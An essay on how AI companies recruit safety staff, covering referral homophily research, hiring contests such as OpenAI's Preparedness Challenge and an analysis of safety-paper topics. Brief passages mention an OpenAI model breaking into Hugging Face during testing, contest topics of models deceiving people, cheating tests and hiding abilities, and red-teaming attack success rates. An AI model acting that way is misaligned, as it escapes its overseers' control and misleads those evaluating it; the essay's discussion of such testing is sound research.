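Sociologists call people's tendency to form ties with others like themselves homophily. It can affect referrals through both whom people know and whom they choose to recommend. Suppose a safety researcher knows 20 people who could do a job, and 18 of them work in machine learning. If the researcher picks one at random, there is a 90% chance of recommending someone in machine learning, even without a preference for similar people. Choice plays a part if the researcher passes over a better-suited contact from a bank to recommend someone in machine learning.

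If staff choose to refer people like themselves, a company can correct for this by asking them for a particular kind of person. Asking won't help if none of them know anyone suitable.

*Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, 2018) reports an experiment in Malawi that separated the two causes. A research organisation recruiting survey workers put up flyers and tested everyone who came. It then offered each applicant a fee to recommend a friend or relative. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant a letter requesting a man, a woman or someone of either sex.

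Women made up 38% of the people who answered the flyers. When applicants could choose freely, 43% of the women's referrals were women, but only 23% of the men's were. The men could have referred more women, since those whose letter asked for a woman made a referral just as often as those whose letter asked for a man (84% of the time), and the women they referred were about as likely to qualify.

Men seem to refer mostly other men by choice, though not necessarily out of prejudice. Beaman and colleagues note that an applicant might just mention the job to the next person they meet, and men often spend their time with other men. A bonus for recommending someone who qualified made little difference. Women made up 21% of men's referrals with the bonus and 23% without it.

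Asking for a different kind of person did lower the share of referrals who qualified when the bonus was on offer. Among men who could earn it, 62% of referrals qualified when the letter asked for a man and 41% when it asked for a woman. The men may have been worse at judging which women would do well, or found it harder to persuade the strongest women to apply. An engineer at an AI company who has to recommend a fraud investigator could easily have both problems.

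In *Gender homophily in job referrals*, Hederos and Sandberg (2022) asked 454 students at a Swedish business school to recommend a fellow student for a real part-time job. The students could earn 5,000 kronor if the company hired that person. Almost three in four recommended someone of their own gender. The students also listed five friends at the school, and the gender mix of their friendships seemed to be an important reason they favored their own gender. Differences in how men and women judged skills did not seem to contribute.

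But people choose their friends, and those choices can limit whom they can later recommend. Chance also affects who becomes friends. Friebel, Lalanne and colleagues (2021) studied new university students whom the university had assigned to groups at random. Both women and men were much more likely to befriend same-gender students from their own group, and the effect was stronger for women. In a laboratory game, women showed no built-in preference for other women, but they were less flexible than men in dealing with people they had already played with, which was enough to produce homophily. If friendships among AI safety fellows form in a similar way, an arbitrary grouping in the first week could affect whom they recommend years later.

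Two other studies make it harder to generalise. *Gender Bias in Job Referrals* reports a laboratory experiment in which everyone's network contained equal numbers of men and women. Women tended to favour women, while men gave little weight to gender. This is roughly the reverse of what happened in Malawi. Gallen and Wasserman (2022) studied a website that connects students with alumni mentors. Female students disproportionately contacted female mentors, but only because they lacked information about how good the mentors were.

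An AI company therefore can't assume it knows why its staff recommend similar people. It could find out fairly cheaply by copying the Malawi experiment, asking some employees to recommend anyone suitable and others to recommend someone who knows about, say, medicine or financial crime. If the second group could name good candidates, the company would know that its staff had useful contacts they weren't mentioning. If not, it would have to advertise elsewhere.

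### How long a skew lasts

A simple calculation shows that a team of similar people won't necessarily stay that way forever, even if its members recommend people like themselves.

Let r be the share of new hires who come through referrals, and let h be the probability that a referral copies the referrer's type, such as "trained in machine learning". All other hires, including the referrals that don't copy, are random draws from the pool of candidates. Then:

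next cohort's share = r × h × (current share) + (1 − r × h) × (pool's share)

Suppose 90% of the current staff trained in machine learning, compared with half of the pool. If r is 0.7 and h is 0.6, then r × h is 0.42, and the next cohort's share is 0.42 × 90% + 0.58 × 50%, or about 67%. If that cohort makes the next round of referrals, the share in the cohort after it falls to about 57%.

In these referrals, people recommend their own type 80% of the time. This includes chance matches, which make up half of the referrals that don't copy the referrer's type. That is slightly more often than the Swedish students recommended their own gender, but the skew towards the referrer's type still fades quickly.

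The table compares this case with two others. In one, 80% of the pool trained in machine learning. In the other, the pool is evenly split, but staff who trained in machine learning make twice as many referrals per person as their colleagues.

| | Current staff | Next cohort | Second | Third | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pool | 90% | 67% | 57% | 53% | 50% |
| Pool 80% machine learning | 90% | 84% | 82% | 81% | 80% |
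| Even pool, unequal referring | 90% | 69% | 63% | 62% | 61% |

In this calculation, the tendency to recommend similar people only delays change if it acts alone. A skew lasts if the candidate pool is skewed or if one group makes more referrals. A company whose advert reaches only readers of AI safety newsletters could stop using referrals and still hire similar people.

The delay can still be long because staff don't all leave when a new cohort arrives. Suppose a team of 50 is 90% machine-learning researchers, hires 10 people a year and loses nobody. If everyone on the team makes referrals at the same rate and the candidate pool is evenly split, the team will still be about 77% machine-learning researchers after five years, when it has doubled in size, and AI models could change enormously in that time.

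*The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model. Each retiring worker recommends one person from the next generation. The employer can see how good that person is and hires either them or an unknown candidate from the open pool. The pool includes people other employers have turned down, which makes it less attractive and gives referred candidates a further advantage.

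In this model, the long-run outcome depends on whether referrals are balanced. Referrals are balanced if two groups that are employed in proportion to their size also receive referrals in proportion to their size. In that case, any gap in employment eventually closes, however strongly people tend to refer others from their own group, though it may take generations. If one group gets more than its share of referrals, it keeps its advantage in employment.

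In the Malawi referrals, men strongly favoured men, while women only slightly favoured women. Suppose an employer filled 70% of its jobs through referrals like these and the rest from people who answered flyers. Women's share of the staff would settle at about 32%, although women made up 38% of those who answered the flyers. This assumes that men and women make referrals equally often and that the employer accepts all referrals at the same rate.

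*The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, a review published by IZA World of Labor, describes research suggesting that members of minorities may hesitate to recommend anyone if a bad referral could damage their own reputation. The only lawyer on a team of engineers might hesitate for the same reason. If the lawyer does recommend a former colleague, the engineers may find that person's record hard to judge and choose someone whose former supervisor they know.

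Balanced referrals may also fail to close the gap if people must invest time or money before they know whether anyone will recommend them. In Bolte and colleagues' model, a group that gets fewer referrals has less reason to pay for training. Fewer of its members become strong candidates, so employers hire fewer of them, and the next generation gets fewer referrals too. A nurse deciding whether to spend six months learning about AI safety faces a similar choice. Eighteen experienced professionals described their attempts to enter the field in interviews conducted in 2026. Seven of them had come to feel that they couldn't keep investing in the move.

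Referrals are also inefficient when they are concentrated on a few people. If five employees all recommend the same person, the company learns about one candidate when it could have learned about five. Bolte and colleagues show that in their model this lowers total productivity, apart from any question of fairness. A team that wanted more variety would also be worse off, because the four people it never heard about might have noticed different risks.

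### From gender to beliefs about danger

The studies in Malawi and Sweden concern gender, so they are only weak evidence about how referrals affect the risks people notice. A man may recommend another man who disagrees with him about nearly everything.

There is some evidence that referred people resemble their referrers in less visible ways. A review from IZA World of Labor describes a study in which truck drivers tended to recommend people with similar productivity, measured by miles driven or accidents. Pallais and Sands found that reliable workers recommended reliable workers, and that people recommended by the least reliable fifth of referrers did worse than workers with no referral. The IZA review also warns that referrals might reduce the variety of opinions and ideas in a firm, but it gives no direct measurements of this.

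Employees might resemble the people they recommend more closely in beliefs than in gender. Many people in AI safety meet through courses, fellowships and reading groups on the subject, so they may become friends partly because they worry about the same things. Judgements of quality could also favour people with similar beliefs. Organisations told MATS Research that they prize "research taste", which includes the ability to pick out promising directions. An employee who thinks sabotage by models is the most urgent problem may think a friend who agrees has better taste than one who focuses on financial scams.

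Employers' questions can have the same effect. In the 2026 interviews, five people involved in hiring described questions about values that mostly tested familiarity with the AI safety community, for example by asking which events candidates had attended or checking whether they knew the vocabulary. Someone who cares deeply about the dangers of AI but learned about them while working at a hospital could do badly on these questions.

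Friends who share a general outlook can still know very different things. Two people might both believe that AI could threaten humanity, though one has spent ten years securing power stations and the other studying viruses. Each could identify many risks that the other had missed. People also recommend relatives and former classmates, who may work in quite different fields.

Bolte and colleagues cite consistent findings that referred workers tend to be more inventive and productive than others, and slower to leave. The evidence on inventiveness also counts against the idea that referrals simply bring in people with nothing new to say. Inventing a product is a different task from foreseeing how it might go wrong, but both depend on having ideas that colleagues haven't had.

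A company could test whether employees tend to refer people who notice the same risks. It would ask existing staff and new hires who haven't started yet to list what could go wrong with the same product. Suppose a referred hire's list shares six items with the referrer's list and an average of five with other employees' lists. The count of six would overstate homophily, because most of the overlap is what people in the field have in common. Only the extra item suggests that the referrer recommended someone with a similar view of the risks. The company would need to repeat this for many hires, since a difference of one item could easily be chance.

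It should also compare referred hires with people who came through other channels. If both groups' lists overlap equally with the team's, the problem is more likely to be the pool or the later stages of selection than referrals.

### How referrals can widen a team

Referrals can also bring in people the usual hiring process would miss. On oDesk, workers with closer ties to their referrers had weaker CVs, with lower past earnings and fewer degrees, but tended to do better work than their CVs predicted. A close friend may know that someone with a thin CV is excellent, and may be the only person who can persuade an employer to consider them.

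A referrer can also be more similar to the team than their contacts are. Research on gender and ethnic segregation, described by Linköping University (2021), found that hiring through networks can reduce segregation through a "Trojan-horse mechanism". When someone leaves a workplace where they were in a minority, people from that workplace's majority are likely to follow them to the new one.

The same thing could happen with professions. Suppose a machine-learning researcher who spent five years as the only one in a bank's fraud department joins a safety team full of machine-learning researchers. The team looks no more varied than before. But most of the new employee's former colleagues are fraud investigators, and if two of them join by referral, the team will gain knowledge it lacked. The formula above would miss this because it assumes that referred candidates resemble the referrer, not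 the referrer's former colleagues.

In the 1970s the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that distant acquaintances, or "weak ties", help people find jobs because they know different people and hear different news, while close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news. IZA World of Labor reports that early research found job seekers more likely to get referrals from acquaintances than from friends, but newer work with Facebook data suggests that strong ties help more. Both findings could be true. Each acquaintance might be less likely to help than a close friend, but most people have far more acquaintances, so together they could still lead to more jobs.

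Weak ties may lead an employer to people with different concerns, but the referrer usually knows less about them. About half of the referrers on oDesk were in touch with the person they recommended at least once a day, and 7% were in touch once a month or less. Referred workers generally performed better when the tie was closer. A safety researcher can say a great deal about a friend from the same fellowship, but that friend may worry about many of the same dangers. The researcher might know a toxicologist only from one conference dinner, and could tell the company little except that the toxicologist asked good questions. The company could treat that as a reason to offer a work sample test, but not as a recommendation to hire.

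It would be a mistake to rely entirely on a team's few members from other backgrounds to broaden its recruitment. In Malawi, the share of women among the people women referred was roughly the same as among those who answered the flyers, and women's referrals were, if anything, slightly less likely to qualify. Beaman and colleagues conclude that relying on women's referrals would not have brought in more qualified women than advertising did. Among all applicants who were free to refer either men or women, 28% of qualified referrals were women, compared with 35% of the qualified people who answered the flyers. If a team has only one nurse, an open advert in the right places may do more to recruit others than asking that nurse for referrals.

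A deliberate effort to hire outsiders can also bring more of them into later cohorts, because those hired will make referrals of their own. In Bolte and colleagues' model, a small one-time increase in hiring from the underemployed group almost always raises that group's employment in every later period, though larger increases can sometimes backfire for a while. The cohort formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a company hiring from a pool that is 80% machine-learning researchers makes a special effort that lowers their share of one cohort from 84% to 60%. If it then returns to its usual methods, their share will be about 72% instead of 82% in the next cohort, and 76% instead of 81% in the one after that. The benefit shrinks with each cohort. To sustain it, the company would have to repeat the effort or find a wider pool.

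## Contests: who enters, what is rewarded and who is hired

A company that wants to reach people its staff don't know can hold a contest. Anyone who hears about it can enter, even without a friend on the team or an impressive CV. The benefit to the company depends partly on whether it wants the entries or wants to hire the people who wrote them.

A contest for ideas can keep far more of what comes in than a contest for hiring. Suppose 300 people each describe a danger, and together they identify 40 real ones that the safety team had missed. The team can add all 40 to its list, but if it has two vacancies, it can hire only two of the people. But a list of dangers goes out of date as models change, while a new colleague can examine each new model as it arrives.

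### OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge

When OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023, it launched the Preparedness Challenge both to find less obvious dangers and to recruit staff. It offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in API credits, which pay for the use of OpenAI's models in other software, and said it would look for candidates among the top contenders.

In the entry form for its *Preparedness Challenge*, OpenAI asked people to imagine that they were malicious and had unrestricted access to its speech, image and text models. They had to describe the most unusual catastrophic misuse that was still probable, in two short answers and a document of at most three pages. They then had to imagine that they had joined the Preparedness team and write at most 450 more words.

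OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. It graded each on technical rigour, uniqueness, the scale of the possible damage and clarity, and later published the topics of nine of the ten winning entries. Two concerned medicine: stopping people from getting care, and tampering with a patient's dose. The others were:

- causing a financial crisis in a strategically important country
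- causing plane crashes by interfering with radio frequencies
- running cyberattacks that lock victims' computers until they pay
- choosing targets for blackmail and scams
- identifying private information that people reveal in public
- reverse-engineering classified information
- using hidden instructions to get dangerous answers from a model

The topics range widely, and several seem far from what a machine-learning researcher would think of first. OpenAI wrote that the contest helped it find new types of risk but didn't say which ones were new to its staff, so outsiders can't tell what the contest added to the risks staff already knew about.

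There is even less evidence about hiring. OpenAI mentioned no hires when it announced the winners, and none of them is publicly known to have joined the team through the contest, though some may have joined without publicity. A contest widens access only to the first stage of hiring. Someone who entered in Portuguese, for example, might still have to pass interviews in English and move to San Francisco.

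### Why so many entrants chose persuasion

About 70% of entrants stressed that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive, describing threats such as online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. This much agreement is striking because OpenAI had asked for the most unusual idea that was still probable. People can't easily tell which of their ideas are unusual without seeing what others have written.

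The agreement is good evidence that persuasion was an easy danger to think of in late 2023, but much weaker evidence that people from different backgrounds notice the same risks, because OpenAI had steered entrants towards this one. Its announcement listed individualised persuasion first among catastrophic risks. The only example on the entry form was an attacker who uses GPT-4 and OpenAI's speech models to trick workers at critical facilities into installing malicious software that shuts down the power grid. Models that produce realistic speech and images are also obvious tools for deceiving people.

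Each entrant described only one misuse in detail, so someone who had thought of ten dangers, nine of them unusual, could have submitted the same kind of entry as someone who had thought only of persuasion. The persuasion label is also very broad. Plans to recruit teenagers into an extremist group and to impersonate election officials would both count towards the 70%, though they call for different safeguards.

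If OpenAI had drawn the nine published winners at random, about six would have stressed persuasion. None of the nine titles mentions it, though some of the plans, such as the one about scams, may well depend on persuasion. Grading for uniqueness probably lowered the scores of entries with the most common idea, as OpenAI presumably intended.

### How OpenAI later ranked persuasion

OpenAI was tracking persuasion before the contest closed on 31 December 2023. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, made persuasion one of four tracked categories, each with four levels of risk. At the medium level, a model's writing would be about as persuasive as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. At the critical level, a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI would release only models rated medium or below with safeguards in place.

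Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had reached the medium level by April 2025. That month OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Under its new criteria, it tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to bring about without advanced AI, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

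OpenAI cited this definition of severe harm and wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, without going through them one by one. Political influence might fail the criteria because a campaign that turns voters against each other may take years to do its damage, and people ran such campaigns long before AI. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

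The framework still covers some of the danger. OpenAI still researches whether models can carry out long tasks without human direction, and it counts tricking people as part of that ability when an attack requires it. The power grid attack mentioned in the entry form might therefore still come up.

Outsiders disagreed about the change. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for not even keeping persuasion on its list of risks to research, and praises the first framework for including persuasion. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

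In May 2026 OpenAI partly restored persuasion as a risk category. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation as one of four categories of risk. But OpenAI calls its approach to this category exploratory, has set no levels for it, and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. The ranking could change again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

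OpenAI's staff had noticed the risk of persuasion early, and hundreds of outsiders then pointed it out again. Hiring more people who worried about it would have made a difference only if they had also changed the criteria or convinced managers that persuasion met them. The new laws probably did more to bring persuasion back than any contest entrant did.

### Who wins open contests

Researchers have studied contests in science and software much more closely than contests about AI risks, and one of their findings is encouraging for a company that wants outsiders. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) studied 166 scientific problems large companies had posted on the website InnoCentive. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and the judges did not know who had written each solution. People were more likely to win when the problem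 was further from their own field, and women did significantly better than men.

An outsider may know a method that specialists never use, and anonymous judging stops the specialists from dismissing it because of who suggested it. But these scientists chose which problems to work on, so a physicist who entered a chemistry contest had probably already seen a way to solve the problem. A company that gave chemistry problems to randomly chosen physicists would likely get much worse results. The companies had also stated each problem in advance, so entrants could win without finding a problem themselves.

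A company also has to decide how many people to let into a contest. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) analysed 9,661 software contests. They found that adding competitors gives everyone less reason to work hard, because each has a smaller chance of winning, but makes an exceptional solution more likely.

Suppose each entrant has a 1% chance of an exceptional idea. With ten entrants, the chance that at least one has such an idea is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 100 entrants, it is 63%. Even if the larger crowd discourages people enough to halve each entrant's chance, the figure is still 39%. On a routine problem, where hard work reliably produces a good answer, the extra 90 people would mostly lower everyone's effort.

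This matches Boudreau and colleagues' finding that adding competitors improved results when a problem was uncertain, for instance because it drew on several areas of knowledge, and tended to worsen them when it was not. Looking for unknown dangers in a new model is highly uncertain, so a large contest makes sense. A company that is gathering ideas gains even more from a crowd, since it can keep every good entry, not just the best one.

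### Who chooses to enter

An open contest won't attract everyone equally. In *Do Women Shy Away from Competition? Do Men Compete Too Much?*, Niederle and Vesterlund (2007) had 40 women and 40 men add up sets of two-digit numbers for five minutes at a time. The participants tried two kinds of payment, then chose one for the next round. They could take 50 cents per correct answer or enter a tournament that paid the best of four people $2 per correct answer and the others nothing.

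Someone with a one-in-four chance of winning would earn the same on average whether or not they chose the tournament. Women and men did about equally well at the sums, but 73% of the men chose the tournament, compared with 35% of the women. Many of the best women stayed out, and many weak men entered. Confidence explained part of the gap, as 75% of the men and 43% of the women believed they were the best in their group of four.

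Adding numbers in a laboratory is very different from describing catastrophes, but a person's profession could also affect whether they enter a contest. A fraud investigator who has never used an AI company's products may not enter because they assume programmers will win, even if the investigator knows about a danger that every programmer has missed.

The prize also affects who enters. If 300 people entered the Preparedness Challenge, ten prizes of $25,000 in credits would be worth about $830 per entrant on average. Credits are nearly as good as cash for a start-up that builds software on OpenAI's models, but a nurse would have little use for them. A contest that only AI safety newsletters mention will miss most outsiders, as a job advert there would. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues count prize competitions among the practices through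 which the AI safety community spreads its own ideas.

### What bug bounties add

A bug bounty is a standing contest in which a company pays outsiders who report security flaws. The company usually pays only the first person to report each flaw, and pays nothing for a flaw it already knows about, however good the report. This directly rewards people for finding flaws that others have missed.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) analysed 35 public bug bounty programmes. A researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme fell quickly, and companies could hardly raise rewards fast enough to compensate. Researchers therefore had good reason to move to newly launched programmes, where easy flaws remained. Companies benefit from attracting as many researchers as they can, because a larger group has more kinds of expertise.

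Similarly, people on a safety team who have examined the same model for a year may have noticed nearly everything they are likely to notice, so a newcomer could add more without being more skilled. But part of the decline in bug bounties happens because somebody has already reported the easy flaws, and newcomers can't be paid for finding them either. AI companies frequently release new models with new easy flaws, which is a reason to run contests repeatedly.

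### How instructions affect what people find

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some organisers asked for any kind of bad behaviour, while others named one risk and divided it into categories.

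Feffer and colleagues then tested how much the instructions matter, using AI models in place of people. They took five real sets of instructions, from organisations including Anthropic and Meta, and had a model rewrite each one for physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. The rewrites named each harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest also named instructions for making the poison ricin.

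This produced 45 sets of instructions. For each set, an AI attacker wrote 100 attacks and tried them on five models, and another AI model judged whether each attack had worked. After the researchers removed failed responses, they had 20,812 results:

| Instructions | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Broad description of the harm | 18.3% |
| Medium detail | 16.1% |
| Specific description | 17.3% |
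| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 18.7% |

Some results differed widely from the averages. For psychological harm, the specific instructions worked best, succeeding 22.7% of the time. But against GLM-5.2, the largest model in the main experiment, broad instructions about physical harm worked 13.9% of the time and specific ones 5.3%. The specific instructions probably set off the model's safeguards by mentioning something like ricin.

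Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model, which changed them by a factor of 1.31. Those factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%. The main patterns also held when Feffer and colleagues used a leading commercial model as the attacker and when they used it as the target.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-teaming exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions never mentioned. That seems right, and it applies to contests too. The attack success rates are less useful for judging how many kinds of danger a contest will uncover, because they don't measure how much the attacks differed. An example gives an attacker a pattern to copy, so it could raise the success rate while making the attacks more alike. OpenAI's power grid example may have had that effect on human entrants.

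The results for examples and definitions are also less certain than the others. Each of the five original sets of instructions either had them or didn't, so something else about those sets might explain the gap. And language models react strongly to small changes in wording, perhaps more strongly than people do. Someone would need to repeat the experiment with human red-teamers to find out.

### Dangers that fall outside the question

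OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge asked entrants to imagine being malicious. This left out dangers that arise without any malicious person, and a different example would not have fixed that. Constantin reports that when one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing in 2026, the company was not monitoring it because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Someone who foresaw such an accident in 2023 would have had no obvious place on the form to describe it.

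In 2025 OpenAI ran a contest that covered models with bad aims of their own. It offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models that anyone could download and run. The topics of interest included deceiving people, cheating to get a high score and hiding abilities during tests. The contest drew more than 600 submissions, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account by ndurner, who entered it.

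In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Weedon (2025) welcomes the contest but criticises it for not emphasising child sexual abuse material, harmful misinformation or people's emotional attachment to chatbots. Weedon, who used to lead red-teaming at the games company Niantic, worries that dramatic, hypothetical threats will draw attention away from harms that are already happening, and from known weaknesses such as models working less well in some languages.

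OpenAI had good reason to ask for new flaws, because it would have spent a lot of time reading hundreds of reports of familiar ones and learned little. But a well-known danger can still hurt people if nobody has fixed it. Weedon adds that it was unclear which flaws OpenAI already knew about. Without a list of known flaws, entrants had to guess what would count as new, and outsiders who don't follow AI research would probably guess worst. A company could publish its list of known risks with the rules, though it might have to leave out anything that would help attackers.

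Scoring can exclude people even when the contest question is open to them. OpenAI graded the Preparedness Challenge partly on technical rigour, and the top entries included proofs of concept showing that the misuse could work. A nurse who knew how someone might change a patient's dose could lose to a programmer who demonstrated a less likely attack. Demonstrations help judges reject imaginary dangers, but the company could keep that benefit by accepting plain descriptions and having its own engineers test the promising ones.

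### Parameter Golf and AI-assisted entries

OpenAI has also used a contest unrelated to safety to find talent. In Parameter Golf, entrants trained small language models to predict text as accurately as possible. The model and its training code had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight powerful chips. Over eight weeks, more than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*.

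OpenAI wrote that the contest became a meaningful way to discover talent, which had been one of its goals, but did not say how many entrants it hired. A contest like this is essentially a very large work-sample test. It can identify people with great persistence and no credentials, as Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers did. But all the entrants were trying to improve the same metric, so their results are little evidence of which dangers they would notice.

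The vast majority of entrants mentioned using AI agents. These helped people set up experiments and understand unfamiliar code more quickly, so more of them could take part. An agent could help someone who understands hospitals but can't program to demonstrate a danger they could otherwise only describe. A sponsor also gave $1 million worth of computing.

Agents also made many of the entries more alike. Entrants could see the leading submissions, and many made only small changes to them. This spread good ideas quickly, but when a submission that broke the rules scored unusually high, other people's agents sometimes copied it and repeated the mistake. OpenAI ran a separate track for more experimental work, judged mainly on technical interest, and its three favourites were not necessarily the top three by performance.

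In a contest about risks, the company could reduce copying by keeping entries secret until the deadline. Secrecy wouldn't help much if entrants all asked the same AI model for ideas, but a follow-up interview about an unfamiliar product would show what each could think of alone.

Contests can also attract too many entries for staff to inspect each one by hand. At times OpenAI received hundreds of Parameter Golf submissions a day, so it built an AI tool to monitor them and flag some for human review. Such a tool can check fairly reliably whether a submission breaks a size limit, but recognising an important danger that nobody has described before is much harder. A tool that sorts entries by how well they match known risks could rank low the ones the company held the contest to find.

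### Three ways to choose the winners

Suppose a company asks six people to list what could go wrong with a new AI product, and wants to hire two of them. Between them they list ten real risks and three false alarms:

| Entrant | Judges' score out of 10 | Real risks listed | False alarms | Share of list that nobody else has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 to 5 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 8 | 1 to 4 | 0 | 0% |
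| C | 7 | 2 to 5 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 6 | 4, 6, 7 and 8 | 0 | 75% |
| E | 4 | 9 | 2 | 100% |
| F | 3 | 10 | 1 | 100% |

If the company picks the highest scores, it hires A and B, who together cover five of the ten risks. B adds nothing to A's list. If it picks the most unusual lists, it hires E and F, who together cover two risks and list more false alarms than real risks. If it picks the pair that covers the most risks, it hires A and D, who cover eight. The judges ranked D fourth, perhaps because D wrote about fraud and could not demonstrate an attack.

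The company can also keep all six lists, whoever it hires. It would then have all ten real risks, but would also have to check three false alarms.

Severity could change the choice. If risk 9 were a way to build a weapon and mattered ten times as much as any other risk, A and E would be the best pair, despite E's false alarms. The judges' own knowledge could also affect it. If none of them knew anything about fraud, they might dismiss everything on D's list except risk 4.

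The company also needs a list of ideas from each entrant. When each person sends only one, as in the Preparedness Challenge, the company can choose ten ideas that don't overlap, but it learns little about what else those entrants would notice.

If OpenAI has kept the hundreds of entries from 2023, it could check whether its judges gave the highest rankings to the entrants who foresaw later misuse of its models.

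## Whether team composition explains which risks AI companies study or miss

Hiring different people changes which risks an AI company studies only if its safety staff help choose what to study. Outsiders can often see that a company's researchers have similar backgrounds and publish on only a few subjects. Their backgrounds may explain the narrow focus, but a budget, a manager's instructions or a legal department could have led a completely different staff to write the same papers.

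### The case that a narrow community has a narrow agenda

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe people in AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to the study of existential risk, to longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future) and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

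Ahmed and colleagues looked at four places where the AI safety community forms and spreads its ideas. Career advisers and web forums recruit people and give them things to read. People learn what is urgent from forecasts of AI progress. In research papers, they turn their worries into technical problems, and prize competitions pay people to work on those problems. A student could go from a reading group to a job at an AI company and hear much the same account of the danger at every stage.

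The study describes a whole field rather than any company's team. It also doesn't examine other communities in depth, so it can't show that a more varied community would have chosen different subjects. According to CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, the researchers began a second project on how people who work on AI alignment do their jobs. That is closer to what an employer would need to know.

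Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that funders and researchers cluster in a few buildings in a few cities, and that many are friends, colleagues or couples. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers for a surge of work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. This criticism comes partly from inside the community, since Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is among the field's biggest donors.

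Insular teams might also see dangers that aren't there. Transformer quotes researchers who worry that studies of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, are repeating the mistakes of ape-language research 50 years ago. People who already expect a model to scheme may read too much into an odd result. A like-minded team could therefore raise more false alarms about the danger it expects while overlooking others.

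Other critics say that people who work on alignment are mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds, and that they overlook harms to everyone else. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) summarise this complaint in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, but they present it as part of a stereotyped quarrel and stress that views within each camp vary a lot. They think the quarrel stems partly from disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. Two people with the same degree and upbringing could easily disagree about that.

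### What 2,182 safety papers show

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers 69,290 main-track papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. A language model screened the titles and abstracts and picked out 3,172 possible safety papers. A second version of the model checked those more closely and kept the 2,182 in which safety was a main goal.

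Three subjects made up 72% of the papers: interpretability (35%), red-teaming (19%) and alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as intended (18%). The table shows the kinds of method and evidence these papers used, with ethics papers for comparison. A paper could use more than one kind.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
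| Models' internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only about 24 of the safety papers studied people, and 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups in their abstracts. Silva, whose main subject is racism, found eight safety papers that mentioned race and none that named Black communities. Silva concludes that the field's definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe.

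The 72% figure is weaker evidence of narrow thinking than it looks, because interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training are methods that can each be applied to different risks. One red-teaming paper might examine bomb-making instructions and another bad medical advice. The model also gave each paper only one main subject, so a paper on safeguards against biological weapons could count under safeguards rather than biology.

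Silva's definition of safety explains part of the gap between the two columns. It was deliberately narrow, based on companies' own frameworks, and put most research on harm to people and groups under ethics. A study of teenagers who become dependent on a chatbot would therefore probably count as ethics, even if a company's safety team wrote it. The sorting was also uncertain in places. When another model repeated it, the two models agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper's main concern was central enough to keep, but much of that agreement could have been due to chance.

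Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risk. AI safety researchers are known for worrying about these dangers, so if their worries alone set the research agenda, there should have been many more such papers.

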